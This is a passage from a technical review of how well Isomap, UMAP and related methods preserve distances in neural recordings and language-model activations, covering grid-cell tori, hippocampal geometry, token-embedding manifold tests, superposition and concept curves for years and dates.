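The test used a version of UMAP's first step, so it was not fully independent of UMAP. Gardner and colleagues weighted the links between 1,200 representative points much as UMAP does, and used the negative logarithm of each merged weight as the distance. Apart from the merging, this is the original distance in units specific to each point. The test can therefore detect loops but does not measure their lengths in activation space. But it omits UMAP's layout step, so the result does not depend on a starting layout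 or on reducing the data to three dimensions.

Hole counts do not always identify a shape. For example, a sphere with two separate wire loops attached has the same counts as a torus. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* states that the counts determine the topology if the shape is a closed, orientable surface without edges or singular points. The sphere with wires does not meet these conditions because the wires are one-dimensional.

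Gardner and colleagues therefore also assigned two angles to each moment of activity, one for each loop of the torus. The two axes met at 60°, as expected for a hexagonal lattice, and most cells fired at a single location on the torus. They compared how well position on the torus and position on the floor predicted each cell's firing. To avoid circularity, they took the torus coordinates from a session in a different environment and left out the cell they were predicting. Position on the torus was the better predictor in five of the six modules.

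These results establish the topology and show that nearby positions on the floor correspond to nearby positions on the torus, but they do not show that distances match. Gardner and colleagues warn that the mapping from physical to neural position may not preserve distances, because walls, corners and landmarks distort the grid pattern. On a wheel-shaped track, the torus persisted even though the grid pattern, which relates it to distances on the floor, lost its strict regularity. Each cell's location on the torus moved by an average of 31.5° between environments, compared with 135.8° in shuffled data.

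### The conformal isometry hypothesis

According to the *conformal isometry hypothesis*, grid cells preserve physical distance locally. If **v**(**x**) is a module's activity at position **x**, then for a small step **dx**,

$$\lVert \mathbf v(\mathbf x+\mathbf{dx})-\mathbf v(\mathbf x)\rVert\approx s(\mathbf x)\,\lVert \mathbf{dx}\rVert$$

The scale *s* must be the same in every direction but may vary from place to place. If *s* is constant, the map is a scaled Riemannian isometry. Within a single module, the hypothesis can hold only locally, because positions one grid period apart have the same activity, so the neural distance between them is zero. Even a perfect Isomap picture of one module could not show how far apart two distant places in a room are.

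An idealised module satisfies the hypothesis exactly. Suppose each cell's firing pattern is the sum of three plane waves with directions 60° apart, and the cells' patterns are evenly shifted relative to each other. Up to a constant factor, distances between states are then the same as if each state had six coordinates, the sine and cosine of each wave's phase. A small step of length ε in direction θ changes the three phases by *k*ε times cos θ, cos(θ − 60°) and cos(θ − 120°), where *k* is 2π divided by the wavelength. The squared neural distance is

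$$k^2\varepsilon^2\left[\cos^2\theta+\cos^2(\theta-60^\circ)+\cos^2(\theta-120^\circ)\right]=\tfrac32k^2\varepsilon^2$$

which does not depend on the direction or the starting position. Gardner and colleagues found that six principal components explained an unusually large share of the variance in their modules, which fits this model.

Two waves at right angles, which produce a square lattice, also satisfy the hypothesis for very small steps. But for a step of a quarter of a wavelength, the straight-line neural distance varies with direction by about 5% in the square lattice and only 0.1% in the hexagonal one. The hypothesis may therefore explain why grid patterns are hexagonal. This calculation shows that ideal grid cells could preserve local distances, but finding out whether real ones do requires recordings.

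In *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry*, Ye and Wessel (2025) used Gardner and colleagues' recordings to fit a smooth surface that gives the average activity for each position and running speed. At each point, they calculated how the activity changes per unit step in two perpendicular directions on the floor. These two changes form the sides of a parallelogram whose area measures the local scale of the surface.

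In all nine datasets, both this area and the overall radius of the surface increased with speed, so the same two places on the floor are further apart in activation space when the rat runs faster. Noise also increased, but by less, and a classifier distinguished places 10 cm apart more accurately at higher speeds. A picture that combines all speeds mixes surfaces of different sizes, and no single scale factor converts physical distance to neural distance.

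This result is compatible with the hypothesis if speed enlarges the surface equally in every direction. The increase in area can't show that it does, because perpendicular sides of lengths 2 and 2 enclose the same area as sides of lengths 1 and 4. A direct test would check whether the two sides are equally long and perpendicular at every position. If the torus keeps its shape, the hypothesis probably fails wherever a wall stretches the grid pattern more in one direction than the other. The evidence for local isometry is therefore stronger for the head-direction ring than for grid cells.

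### Distances and dimensions in the hippocampus

The hippocampus also represents an animal's position. Low and colleagues in 2018 and Nieh and colleagues in 2021 studied the hippocampus with Manifold Inference from Neural Dynamics (MIND). Chung and Abbott explain that MIND defines the distance between nearby states from the probability that activity passes from one to the other. Two states can therefore be close even if the straight line between them is long.

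This makes MIND's distances depend on the animal's behaviour. For instance, if a rat stops using a shortcut between two places, transitions between the corresponding states become rarer and the distance between them may grow, even if the cells still respond to each place as before. MIND can identify the dimensions along which activity varies during a task, but its distances do not estimate distance on the floor or geodesic distance as Isomap defines it.

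Physical position is also an incomplete check in the hippocampus. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues cite work, including that of Nieh and colleagues, suggesting that hippocampal activity represents both location and other features of a task. Two visits to the same place may therefore produce different activity, so an algorithm that separates them is not necessarily wrong.

*Distinct manifold encoding of navigational information in the subiculum and hippocampus* estimated the number of dimensions in recordings from rats in a T-shaped maze by counting how many neighbours lie within a given radius of each point. If the data have *D* dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the count by about 2^*D*. The estimates were about three dimensions in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, and five in the neighbouring subiculum. A two-dimensional picture would therefore distort or discard part of the structure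 in both areas, although the number of dimensions alone does not determine the distances between points.

Zhang, Rich and colleagues (2022) report in *Hippocampal spatial representations exhibit a hyperbolic geometry that expands with experience* that CA1 neurons in rats represent space on an exponential scale, with a hyperbolic geometry. In hyperbolic space, the circumference of a circle grows exponentially with its radius, so no flat picture can reproduce all the distances. They also found that the representation expands in proportion to the logarithm of the time spent exploring, so it would expand as much between 10 and 20 minutes as between 20 and 40. If they are right, there is no fixed conversion between physical distance and distance in CA1.

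### Isomap and UMAP on responses in visual cortex

*Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (Efe and Ozakin, 2026) compared Isomap and UMAP with its own method on recordings of 110 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The mice saw striped patterns at six orientations, 30° apart. Because a striped pattern looks the same after half a turn, the orientations form a loop that closes at 180°. The data contained about 1,100 responses, and none of the methods used the orientation labels.

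Efe and Ozakin's method learns a rotation of activation space and a filter that together keep the statistics of the output the same when the output is shifted. To estimate orientations with Isomap and UMAP, they made two-dimensional embeddings and measured the angle of each point around the average position. The circular correlation between the estimated and true orientations was 0.851 for their method, 0.551 for Isomap and 0.347 for UMAP.

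They tuned Isomap and UMAP but used fixed settings for their own method, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But the comparison favours their method because they restricted its output to the lowest frequency, which suits a single position on a loop. Isomap and UMAP don't assume a loop, and the neural responses also varied with factors such as the animal's movement and excitement. If a plot contains a folded or broken ring, angles around its centre can be wrong even when most points have the correct neighbours.

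The ranking of Isomap and UMAP may also be specific to these data. When Efe and Ozakin used both methods to reconstruct images of digits from shuffled pixels, UMAP did better, with correlations of 0.790 and 0.702 for two image sizes, compared with 0.763 and 0.611 for Isomap.

The visual-cortex test mainly measures whether the methods recover the order of orientations around a loop. A high circular correlation does not show that neighbouring orientations are equally far apart in activation space. Efe and Ozakin acknowledge that their method can distort the result when the data only partly fit its assumptions of symmetry and locality. The method might therefore space the orientations evenly even if their spacing in activation space is uneven.

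## Whether network activations meet the methods' assumptions

Isomap's guarantees assume that the data points lie densely on one smooth manifold, with little noise. UMAP also assumes that the points are sampled evenly. Activations from language models often violate these assumptions, but researchers can correct some violations before running an algorithm.

### Whether the points lie on one smooth manifold

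A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and first converts each token to a fixed vector. Researchers call this vector a token embedding, but it is unrelated to the embeddings that UMAP produces. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested whether these vectors lie on a smooth manifold.

They estimate dimension by counting neighbours, as in the rat recordings from the T-shaped maze. If *N*(*r*) is the number of other tokens within a distance *r* of a token, then on an *n*-dimensional manifold

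$$\log N(r)\approx n\log r+\text{constant}$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. A significant change in slope is therefore evidence against a manifold, as long as *r* is smaller than the manifold's reach.

They also test a more lenient hypothesis, that the tokens form a smooth *fibre bundle*. A narrow strip of paper, for example, is a fibre bundle that looks two-dimensional at radii smaller than its width and one-dimensional at larger radii. The slope in a fibre bundle can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise.

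| Model | Tokens | Rejections of a manifold | Share of tokens | Median dimension, small radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 108 | 5 |

The fibre bundle test gave 19 rejections in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia.

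Robinson and colleagues rejected regularity for a token's neighbourhood when the *p*-value was below 0.001. If every neighbourhood were regular, chance would put about one token in a thousand below that threshold, or roughly 50, 32, 32 and 50 tokens in the four models. The observed counts are only slightly higher. The paper reports that its *p*-values account for multiple testing. If so, chance does not explain the counts. Even if the values were uncorrected, the smallest one in each model would stay below 0.01 after being multiplied by the number of tokens. There is therefore good evidence that each model has at least one irregular neighbourhood, but the number of irregular tokens is less certain.

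A rejection can mean that the space has a sharp tip or a pinch near that token, or that a smooth manifold bends so tightly there that its reach is smaller than Robinson and colleagues assumed. They estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. Both cases are a problem for Isomap, which needs very short links where a manifold bends tightly and has no guarantee at a pinch. Failing to reject the hypothesis for the other 99.9% of tokens does not confirm it for them. Robinson and colleagues also conclude that none of the four vocabularies forms a single manifold, because the estimated dimension varies so much from token to token. UMAP would not reveal this, since it fits a smooth structure to any data.

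Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, they report that token embeddings have low local dimension and suggest that low-dimensional manifolds approximate them. For each token, they counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance among its 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 medium, whose embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, their example tokens needed between 508 and 635 components. But points from a Gaussian cloud, which has no low-dimensional structure, needed 611, and the lowest example, the token "56", was only 17% below that. Lee and colleagues caution that the absolute values depend on their settings. Their more reliable finding is that tokens with lower values tend to have neighbours with related meanings.

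The two results are compatible. A sheet of paper with a wire attached has two dimensions on the sheet and one along the wire, but it is not a manifold at the point where they join. Mathematicians call such a space *stratified*. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accepts the evidence against a single manifold and assumes only that a manifold approximates the data within each small enough neighbourhood. Lee and colleagues' measure also averages over a large region, so it cannot detect a change of dimension within that region.

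The estimates also depend heavily on scale and on the kind of token. Llemma's median dimension is 4,096 at small radii and 11 at larger ones. In *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis*, Dey, Robinson and colleagues (2024) used a similar counting method and found a median of 498 for GPT-2's non-numeric tokens and 15.8 for its numeric ones. A claim that activations are "low-dimensional" therefore means little unless it specifies the radius and the kind of token.

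All of this is about a model's input vectors, not the activations in its later layers. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities generally persist into a model's output if, among other conditions, the tokens fit inside a manifold with fewer than half as many dimensions as the vectors. By their small-radius estimates, Mistral and Pythia meet these conditions but GPT-2 and Llemma do not.

Direct evidence about later layers is mixed. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal states of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models have low curvature and a dimension of about 15 to 22, in spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) cites other measurements in which the local dimension of such states varies widely. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) points out that an average can hide this variation. In the game-playing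 network it studied, the local dimension was higher near goals and in complex situations where the network's choice of action seemed uncertain.

The manifold hypothesis is much easier to satisfy for a single concept. The wire alone is a manifold, even though the sheet and wire together are not. Similarly, activations for the years of a century can lie on a smooth curve even if the model's activations as a whole do not form a manifold.

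### Many features in one activation

The activation for "Tuesday" in a sentence about a dentist depends on more than the day. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, describes an activation as a sum:

$$x=\phi(z)+\eta(\xi)$$

Here *z* is the value of the concept, such as the weekday, and ξ is everything else about the input. Researchers call this kind of addition *superposition*. If the two parts lie in perpendicular subspaces, squared distances also add:

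$$\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2=\lVert\phi(z_1)-\phi(z_2)\rVert^2+\lVert\eta(\xi_1)-\eta(\xi_2)\rVert^2$$

Suppose that the weekdays are at most 2 units apart under φ and that two sentences are 3 units apart under η. Then "Monday" in the first sentence is closer to "Thursday" in the same sentence than to "Monday" in the second. If every pair of sentences differs this much, the six nearest neighbours of each activation are the other days in the same sentence. UMAP would group the points by sentence, and Isomap's long distances would mostly reflect differences between sentences.

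Feature directions are not always perpendicular, because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) models this as *y* = *Az*, where the matrix *A* compresses *n* features *z* into an *m*-dimensional activation *y*. The similarity between two inputs is then *z*ᵀ*A*ᵀ*Az*′ instead of *z*ᵀ*z*′, so it depends on how the network compresses its features as well as on the features themselves.

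They then compare two networks that have the same *n* features but pack them into *m* dimensions in independent random ways. A standard score, which correlates the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs, is roughly *m*/*n* when *m* is much smaller than *n*. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.09. In their simulations, two networks with identical features sometimes scored lower than two that shared only some features, because the first pair was more compressed.

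Liu and colleagues note that compression by a suitable projection approximately preserves distances between inputs with few active features. But even small errors can change a point's nearest neighbours when distances are nearly equal, and Isomap, UMAP and t-SNE all depend on those neighbours.

*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) argues more strongly that a model with too few dimensions cannot represent its data isometrically. This may be true of all its features together, but one concept's curve needs only a few dimensions and can keep its exact shape. The paper's experiment does support the concern about neighbours. Images that were close together in the activations of an image network had less consistent rates of cell death than images that were close together after a sparse autoencoder had separated the features.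 (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.)

Researchers therefore need to isolate the part of the activation that represents the concept before they measure distances. They can average the activations over many prompts for each value of the concept. If the rest of the prompt varies independently of the concept, the average for each value is φ(*z*) plus the same constant, which does not affect distances. If they fill every template with every weekday, they can also subtract each template's average activation.

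Modell's *Manifold Probe* instead fits a subspace, in two stages.

1. It finds functions of the concept, such as smooth functions of the year, that a linear formula can predict from the activations.
2. It regresses the activations on these functions to find the direction and size of each one in activation space.

The second stage is essential for measuring distances. The functions from the first stage all have variance 1, so plotting them directly would make a weak direction look as important as a strong one.

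Modell fitted the probe to activations in Llama 2 7B for half of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The resulting curve approximately separated the decades. On the other half, the activations explained between 34% and 44% of the variance in each of five functions that roughly corresponded to decades. Individual works therefore scatter widely around the curve, so building a neighbour graph from them would be risky even after isolating the subspace.

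The probe also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the input. Songs from the 1950s probably differ from recent songs in more than their date, and the fitted curve may include some of those differences. Modell estimates that the probe may need tens of thousands of labelled examples for the largest models.

Isolating a subspace with labels gives up the main advantage of density-based methods for exploration. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) may avoid this by splitting activation space into perpendicular subspaces without labels. It assumes that features come in groups and that only one feature in each group is active at a time. Weekdays seem to fit this assumption, since a date falls on only one day of the week.

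### How prompts determine the sampling

Suppose a researcher has isolated the weekday subspace and has 100 activations for each day. The activations form seven clusters, with nothing between Monday and Tuesday, because no prompt asks about a day between them. If the clusters are tight, every activation has the same day as its 15 nearest neighbours. Isomap's neighbour graph then has seven disconnected pieces, with no path between any two days. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) describes this as a common problem when clusters are tight and far apart, and notes that UMAP has a similar one.

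Adding more prompts per day does not help, because it only adds points to existing clusters. The researcher could link each point to another day by using at least 100 neighbours. But at ordinary settings, UMAP and t-SNE would receive almost no information about which days should be next to each other, so the order of the clusters in the picture could depend largely on the starting layout.

A better option is to replace each cluster with its average and link each average to its two nearest neighbours. If these neighbours are the adjacent days, the graph is a loop and its links have meaningful lengths. The lengths are still only straight-line distances, since the data do not show how a curve would run from Monday to Tuesday, or whether the model has a curve there at all. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) tests this by scoring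 how well each of several candidate shapes, including separate clusters, fits the labelled activations. The best shape was statistically distinguishable from the others in all but one of its datasets.

For concepts with many values, the choice of prompts also sets the density of points along the curve. Suppose a researcher writes the same number of prompts for every year from 1900 to 1999. On the logarithmic scale that fits GPT-2's years, the points are almost six times as sparse at the end of the century as at the start. UMAP tends to even out differences in density, so it could draw the years at equal intervals. A reader might conclude from this that GPT-2 spaces years evenly, when the even spacing would come from the prompts and UMAP's rescaling. Isomap should preserve the uneven spacing if the sampling is dense enough and the noise is low.

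### Noise in thousands of dimensions

A network normally gives the same activations each time it processes the same prompt, so "noise" here mostly means variation from parts of the prompt that the researcher is not studying. A little noise in each coordinate adds up, since two independent noise vectors with standard deviation σ in each of *d* dimensions are about σ√(2*d*) apart.

Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, show the effect with a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and noise of standard deviation 0.25 in each dimension. The noise puts points that should coincide about 2.5 apart. Points on opposite sides of the circle, which should be 2 apart, are about √(2.5² + 2²) = 3.2 apart. MDS on these distances produced a picture with almost no visible hole.

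UMAP and t-SNE still drew a clear loop, because a point's nearest neighbours remain informative even when all distances are similar. This gives them an advantage over methods that try to reproduce the distances directly, but the loop is evidence that they preserve topology, not distances. Isomap has more difficulty because noise accounts for most of the length of each link, so the graph distance between two points is little more than a count of the links between them.

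Noise can also create false links. Damrich and colleagues added ten random links to a neighbour graph of 1,000 points around a noisy circle, which severely distorted the shortest-path distances. *Effective resistance*, which depends on how long a random walk takes to travel between two points and back, hardly changed because it takes all paths into account, so one false link has little influence. But it measures how well connected two points are rather than how far apart they are along the manifold, so it can help Isomap's users find a loop but not measure distances along it. *Geodesic Learning via Unsupervised Decision Forests* (2019) also reports that Isomap fails to build an accurate neighbour graph when there are many noisy dimensions. *MAPLE* (2026) warns that UMAP's graph can connect unrelated points.

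In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021) work out when neighbours remain reliable despite noise. Suppose *y* is truly closer to *x* than *z* is, and each of the *d* dimensions has independent noise. If the gap ‖*x* − *z*‖² − ‖*x* − *y*‖² grows more slowly than √*d* as dimensions are added, the probability of observing *y* and *z* in the correct order approaches one half. If the gap grows faster than √*d*, the observed order is almost always correct, even if noise dominates the distances.

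Suppose that on the noisy circle, *y* is at the same place as *x* and *z* is on the opposite side. By their formula, *y* appears closer to *x* than *z* does about 97% of the time in 50 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of Mistral 7B's activation space, this falls to 61% if the circle's size and the noise in each coordinate stay the same.

Vandaele and colleagues also tested six methods, including Isomap and UMAP, on 25 evenly spaced points along a line in up to 10,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, every method except an autoencoder recovered the order of the points increasingly well if the line grew fast enough, and increasingly badly if it didn't. In a case where neighbours eventually became random, using 50 or 100 points instead of 25 helped PCA but had no clear effect on Isomap and made UMAP worse. They did not test t-SNE, and they scored only the order of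 the points, not the distances between them.

These figures are only illustrative, because real activations don't have equal, independent noise in every coordinate. But they are another reason to isolate a subspace. With σ = 0.25, noise alone separates two points by about 22.6 units in 4,096 dimensions but only 0.6 in three. Averaging activations over 100 independent prompts for each value reduces the noise by another factor of ten.

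### Published plots of networks

Whether these problems undermine a published plot depends on the conclusions drawn from it. *Activation Atlas* (Carter et al., 2019) ran a million images through an image classifier and used UMAP to arrange the activations in two dimensions. It then divided the result into a grid and generated a picture of what the average activation in each cell represents. The pictures require only that activations in the same cell are similar. A claim about the distance between two regions of the atlas would need separate evidence.

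Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) later used UMAP to map the features that sparse autoencoders had found in language models. Each point is a direction from the autoencoder's dictionary, not an activation. The main claim was that related features lie near each other, which is again about neighbourhoods. *Scaling Monosemanticity* measured closeness by the angle between directions, so its lists of neighbouring features do not depend on UMAP's layout.

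In *On Geodesic Distances and Contextual Embedding Compression for Text Classification*, Jha and Mihata (2021) used Isomap to compress 768-dimensional vectors from the language model BERT. They then trained one small classifier on the compressed vectors to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and another to judge whether they were positive or negative. They attributed the compressed vectors' good performance to Isomap's estimates of geodesic distance, so their claim does depend on distances.

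| Vectors | Grammar (Matthews correlation) | Sentiment (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 768 dimensions | 0.455 | 0.847 |
| PCA, 64 dimensions | 0.339 | 0.842 |
| Isomap, 64 dimensions | 0.332 | 0.814 |
| 48 PCA and 16 Isomap dimensions | 0.421 | 0.846 |

The combination of Isomap and PCA did best among the compressed vectors, so Isomap's coordinates contained something useful that PCA's did not. But Isomap alone did worse than PCA on both tasks. Jha and Mihata's results support using Isomap for compression, but not their explanation of why it works, because they did not compare any distances and another nonlinear method might have helped as much.

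Dey and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the token embeddings of GPT-2 and Llemma. Most of GPT-2's 1,694 numeric tokens formed a separate group, and t-SNE can suggest such groups. The researchers calculated local dimensions from the original vectors, and warned that the plot shows something different from these dimensions. However, they inferred from the plots that Llemma's 44 numeric tokens are not near each other, and suggested that this is partly why Llemma is better at mathematics. The inference needs distances measured in the original space. The explanation is also hard to separate from simpler ones, since Llemma has over 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and its developers optimised it for mathematics.

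Recent work has relied less on the layouts. Robinson and colleagues used a t-SNE plot of Mistral's tokens only to locate a close-up, and ran their tests on the original distances. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* describes low-dimensional projections in which internal states become more clustered from layer to layer. A plot alone cannot establish this claim, because it depends on how the spread within clusters compares with the gaps between them. Modell's plots of years and places use three linear coordinates of the fitted manifold, which can hide bends but, unlike UMAP or t-SNE, cannot tear a curve.

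## Distances along concept curves in language models

With labelled activations, a researcher can propose distances between a concept's values and test whether the activations match them. Modell and colleagues compare the proposed distances with path lengths along the curve of activations. Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) instead looks for a linear projection of the activations in which straight-line distances match the proposed ones. The two tests can disagree because a projection can make unevenly spaced activations look evenly spaced.

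### Concepts as metric spaces

Modell and colleagues treat a concept as a *metric space*, a set of values with a distance between each pair. For animal species, the distance could be the number of steps between them in a family tree. A concept that is only present or absent, such as whether a text is in Arabic, is a single point. The same values can form different metric spaces, as years do under calendar distance and logarithmic distance.

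As in the superposition model described earlier, the theory assumes that each concept adds its own vector to the activation. The vector's length measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction, the unit vector *v*, encodes the concept's value. For example, if the concept is the year, *v* traces a curve on a sphere as the year changes.

Modell and colleagues make two hypotheses about this curve. The *continuous correspondence* hypothesis is that *v* = φ(*z*), where *z* is the value of the concept and φ is a continuous function that sends different values to different directions. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the inverse of φ is also continuous, so φ is a homeomorphism. It may still stretch some ranges of values more than others.

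The other hypothesis concerns *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For any two values that are close enough together,

$$\cos\left(\phi(z),\phi(z')\right)=g\left(d(z,z')^2\right)$$

where *d* is the distance on the concept and *g* is a smooth function with *g*′(0) < 0. Nobody needs to know *g*, but it has to be the same function everywhere. If *d* is calendar distance, 1910 and 1911 must be exactly as similar as 1998 and 1999.

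### Why path lengths agree

Under both hypotheses, Modell and colleagues prove that a path η through the concept and the matching path γ through the activations have proportional lengths:

$$L(\gamma)=\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L(\eta)$$

φ scales the length of every path by the same factor, so it maps shortest paths to shortest paths. It is therefore a scaled isometry if we measure distances along the manifold.

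The proof starts with two nearby values a distance *d* apart. Because φ(*z*) and φ(*z*′) have length 1, half the squared chord between them is 1 minus their cosine similarity:

$$\tfrac12\lVert\phi(z)-\phi(z')\rVert^2=g(0)-g(d^2)\approx-g'(0)\,d^2$$

A short chord is therefore about √(−2*g*′(0)) times *d*, with an error of at most a constant times *d*². If we cut a path of length *L* into *n* equal pieces, the error for each piece is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)², so the total error is at most a constant times *L*²/*n*. As *n* grows, this error goes to zero and the sum of the chords approaches the length of the path.

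For example, if φ maps dates to evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the cosine similarity of two dates separated by an angle *d* is cos *d* ≈ 1 − *d*²/2. This gives *g*′(0) = −1/2 and a factor of 1, which is correct because an arc of a unit circle is as long as its angle.

The similarity hypothesis already assumes most of what the theorem concludes. For a curve, it requires the activations to move at the same speed everywhere, which is what isometry with the chosen distance means. The theorem extends this from short steps to long paths, but it does not explain why a model would space its activations this way, so evidence for isometry has to come from measurements.

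The theorem is still useful because it places no condition on how similar distant values are. Even if a curve bends back so that two distant years have similar activations, its length between them still measures their distance.

Modell and colleagues also suggest why such curves bend. Each layer of a network receives the previous layer's output largely through linear operations. If the years lay on a straight line, a linear operation could compute only a shifted and scaled version of the year. If the curve also has coordinates proportional to the square and cube of the year, a linear operation can compute any cubic function of the year. A layer could then respond most strongly to years in the middle of the century, for instance, which it could not do with a straight line.

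### The precursor on matrix factorisation

The 2021 theorem of Whiteley and colleagues on similarities and hidden positions, described earlier, is a precursor of this one. They start with a table whose entries are *f*(*Z*ᵢ, *Z*ⱼ) plus noise, where *Z*ᵢ is the hidden position of item *i*. They first apply *spectral embedding*, which takes the table's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue. The resulting points lie near a manifold with the same dimension as the space of hidden positions.

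If the hidden positions lie on a line, the manifold is a curve, and its speed at position *z* is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y}(z,z)}$$

If *f*(*x*, *y*) = *g*((*x* − *y*)²), this equals √(−2*g*′(0)), the same factor as in the later theorem.

Whiteley and colleagues tested the idea on simulated networks with up to 6,400 nodes, whose hidden positions formed a square grid. They embedded each network in five dimensions. Graph distances between the embedded points roughly matched the true distances, up to the predicted factor of 1/2, while chord distances were badly distorted. Isomap recovered the grid more accurately as the number of nodes grew.

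They also ran t-SNE and UMAP on the spectral embedding in place of Isomap. They concluded that factorising into several dimensions and then applying any of these methods works better than factorising directly into two. The experiment was not designed to rank Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP by how well they preserve distances.

In a real network of flights between about 10,000 airports, spectral embedding alone warped the shape of the United States, while adding Isomap put New York and Los Angeles at opposite ends of the country. In a table of correlations between daily temperatures in 2,211 cities, Isomap's single coordinate changed steadily with latitude. This is evidence that Isomap recovered the order of the latitudes, but it doesn't show whether Isomap recovered their spacing.

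### Years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues tested their hypotheses on years, dates and colours, but only the data for years come from activations inside a language model. They took these activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and used a sparse autoencoder from Engels and colleagues to extract the part that represents the year. For dates and colours, they used an OpenAI text-embedding model that turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. They gave it dates such as "1st January" and short prompts asking about the colour of an object.

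One test plots cosine similarity against squared concept distance. If the similarity hypothesis holds, the points should fall near a single curve that starts falling at distance zero. *Chatterjee's correlation* measures how closely the points follow a curve, and equals 1 if one quantity is an exact function of the other.

The other test checks the theorem's prediction about lengths. Modell and colleagues find shortest paths through a neighbour graph, as Isomap does. They build the graph with the fewest neighbours per point that keep it connected, and compute the Pearson correlation between the path lengths and the proposed distances.

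| Concept | Proposed distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Years, GPT-2 small | Calendar years | Evidence against isometry |
| Years, GPT-2 small | Difference in log(2019 − year) | Pearson correlation 0.99, Chatterjee correlation 0.84 |
| Dates, text embeddings | Days the short way round the calendar | Pearson correlation 0.97 |
| Colours, text embeddings | Angle around the colour wheel | Isometry weakly plausible |

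The Kendall correlation of 0.97 for the order of the years means that only about 1.5% of pairs are out of order. This correlation is the same for calendar years and their logarithms, so only the path lengths distinguish the two scales. For dates, the cosine similarity did not match the calendar at long distances, but this does not contradict the hypothesis, which is only about short distances.

The length test stops before Isomap's final step, which computes coordinates. For an open curve, that step adds no distortion, so Isomap should draw GPT-2's years along a line with roughly logarithmic spacing. For dates, it should draw a ring whose arcs are all too long by about the same factor. Both predictions are inferences from the theory in earlier sections, not measurements.

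The correlations do not rule out somewhat uneven spacing along the curve. If the distance between consecutive dates on a loop varied smoothly over the year, with the largest 1.6 times the smallest, path lengths along the loop would still have a correlation of about 0.97 with calendar distance without noise.

### Choices made after seeing the data

Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithmic scale after calendar distance had failed on the same activations, and a researcher who tries enough scales will eventually find one that fits. They did have an independent reason for counting back from 2019, which is when OpenAI released GPT-2. But the correlation does little to support that particular year, because counting back from 2029 gives distances between years that have a correlation of about 0.997 with those from 2019. With 2029, the speed would rise by a factor of 4.3 over the century instead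 of 6.

A better test would fix the rule in advance and apply it to another model. For a model released in 2024, the rule predicts that the curve moves about five times as fast in 1999 as in 1900. This is close to the prediction for GPT-2, so the test would need to compare the lengths of individual steps.

Modell and colleagues found that text embeddings usually looked isometric to a simple metric space only after they projected them onto the first few principal components. The remaining components often have clear structure, so they doubt that these are mostly noise. They think similarity in the model probably reflects much more than calendar distance. For instance, two holidays could be similar even if they are months apart.

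The result for dates therefore applies only to a projection, since path lengths in the full embedding would include movement in the discarded directions. If a researcher chooses the number of components by looking at the fit, the reported correlation will be too high. The years did not need a projection because the sparse autoencoder had already reduced them to a few dimensions. Their path lengths are those in the autoencoder's reconstruction, which may differ from those in the original activations.

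Modell and colleagues say that one often has to prune the neighbour graph by hand to get reasonable distances. This can bias a test of a proposed distance, because the easiest way to spot a false link is to notice that it joins two values with distant labels, such as March and September. Deleting such links makes the graph agree better with the labels, whether or not the activations do. A researcher could avoid this by pruning with a rule that ignores the labels, such as a limit on link length, and by reporting the correlation before and after pruning.

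### Supervised multidimensional scaling

SMDS avoids the neighbour graph altogether. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias and colleagues give each activation *x*ᵢ a label *y*ᵢ, such as a date, and choose a distance *d* between labels. They look for a matrix *W* that projects the activations into a few dimensions and minimises

$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2-d(y_i,y_j)^2\right)^2$$

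Minimising this directly is expensive, so they solve a simpler problem in two steps.

1. They apply classical MDS to the table of label distances, which gives each label an ideal position. For dates on a circle, these positions form a circle.
2. They use linear regression to predict the ideal positions from the activations, with a small penalty on large weights.

Isomap also uses classical MDS, but it estimates the distances from the activations, whereas SMDS starts with distances the researcher chose and uses the activations only in the second step.

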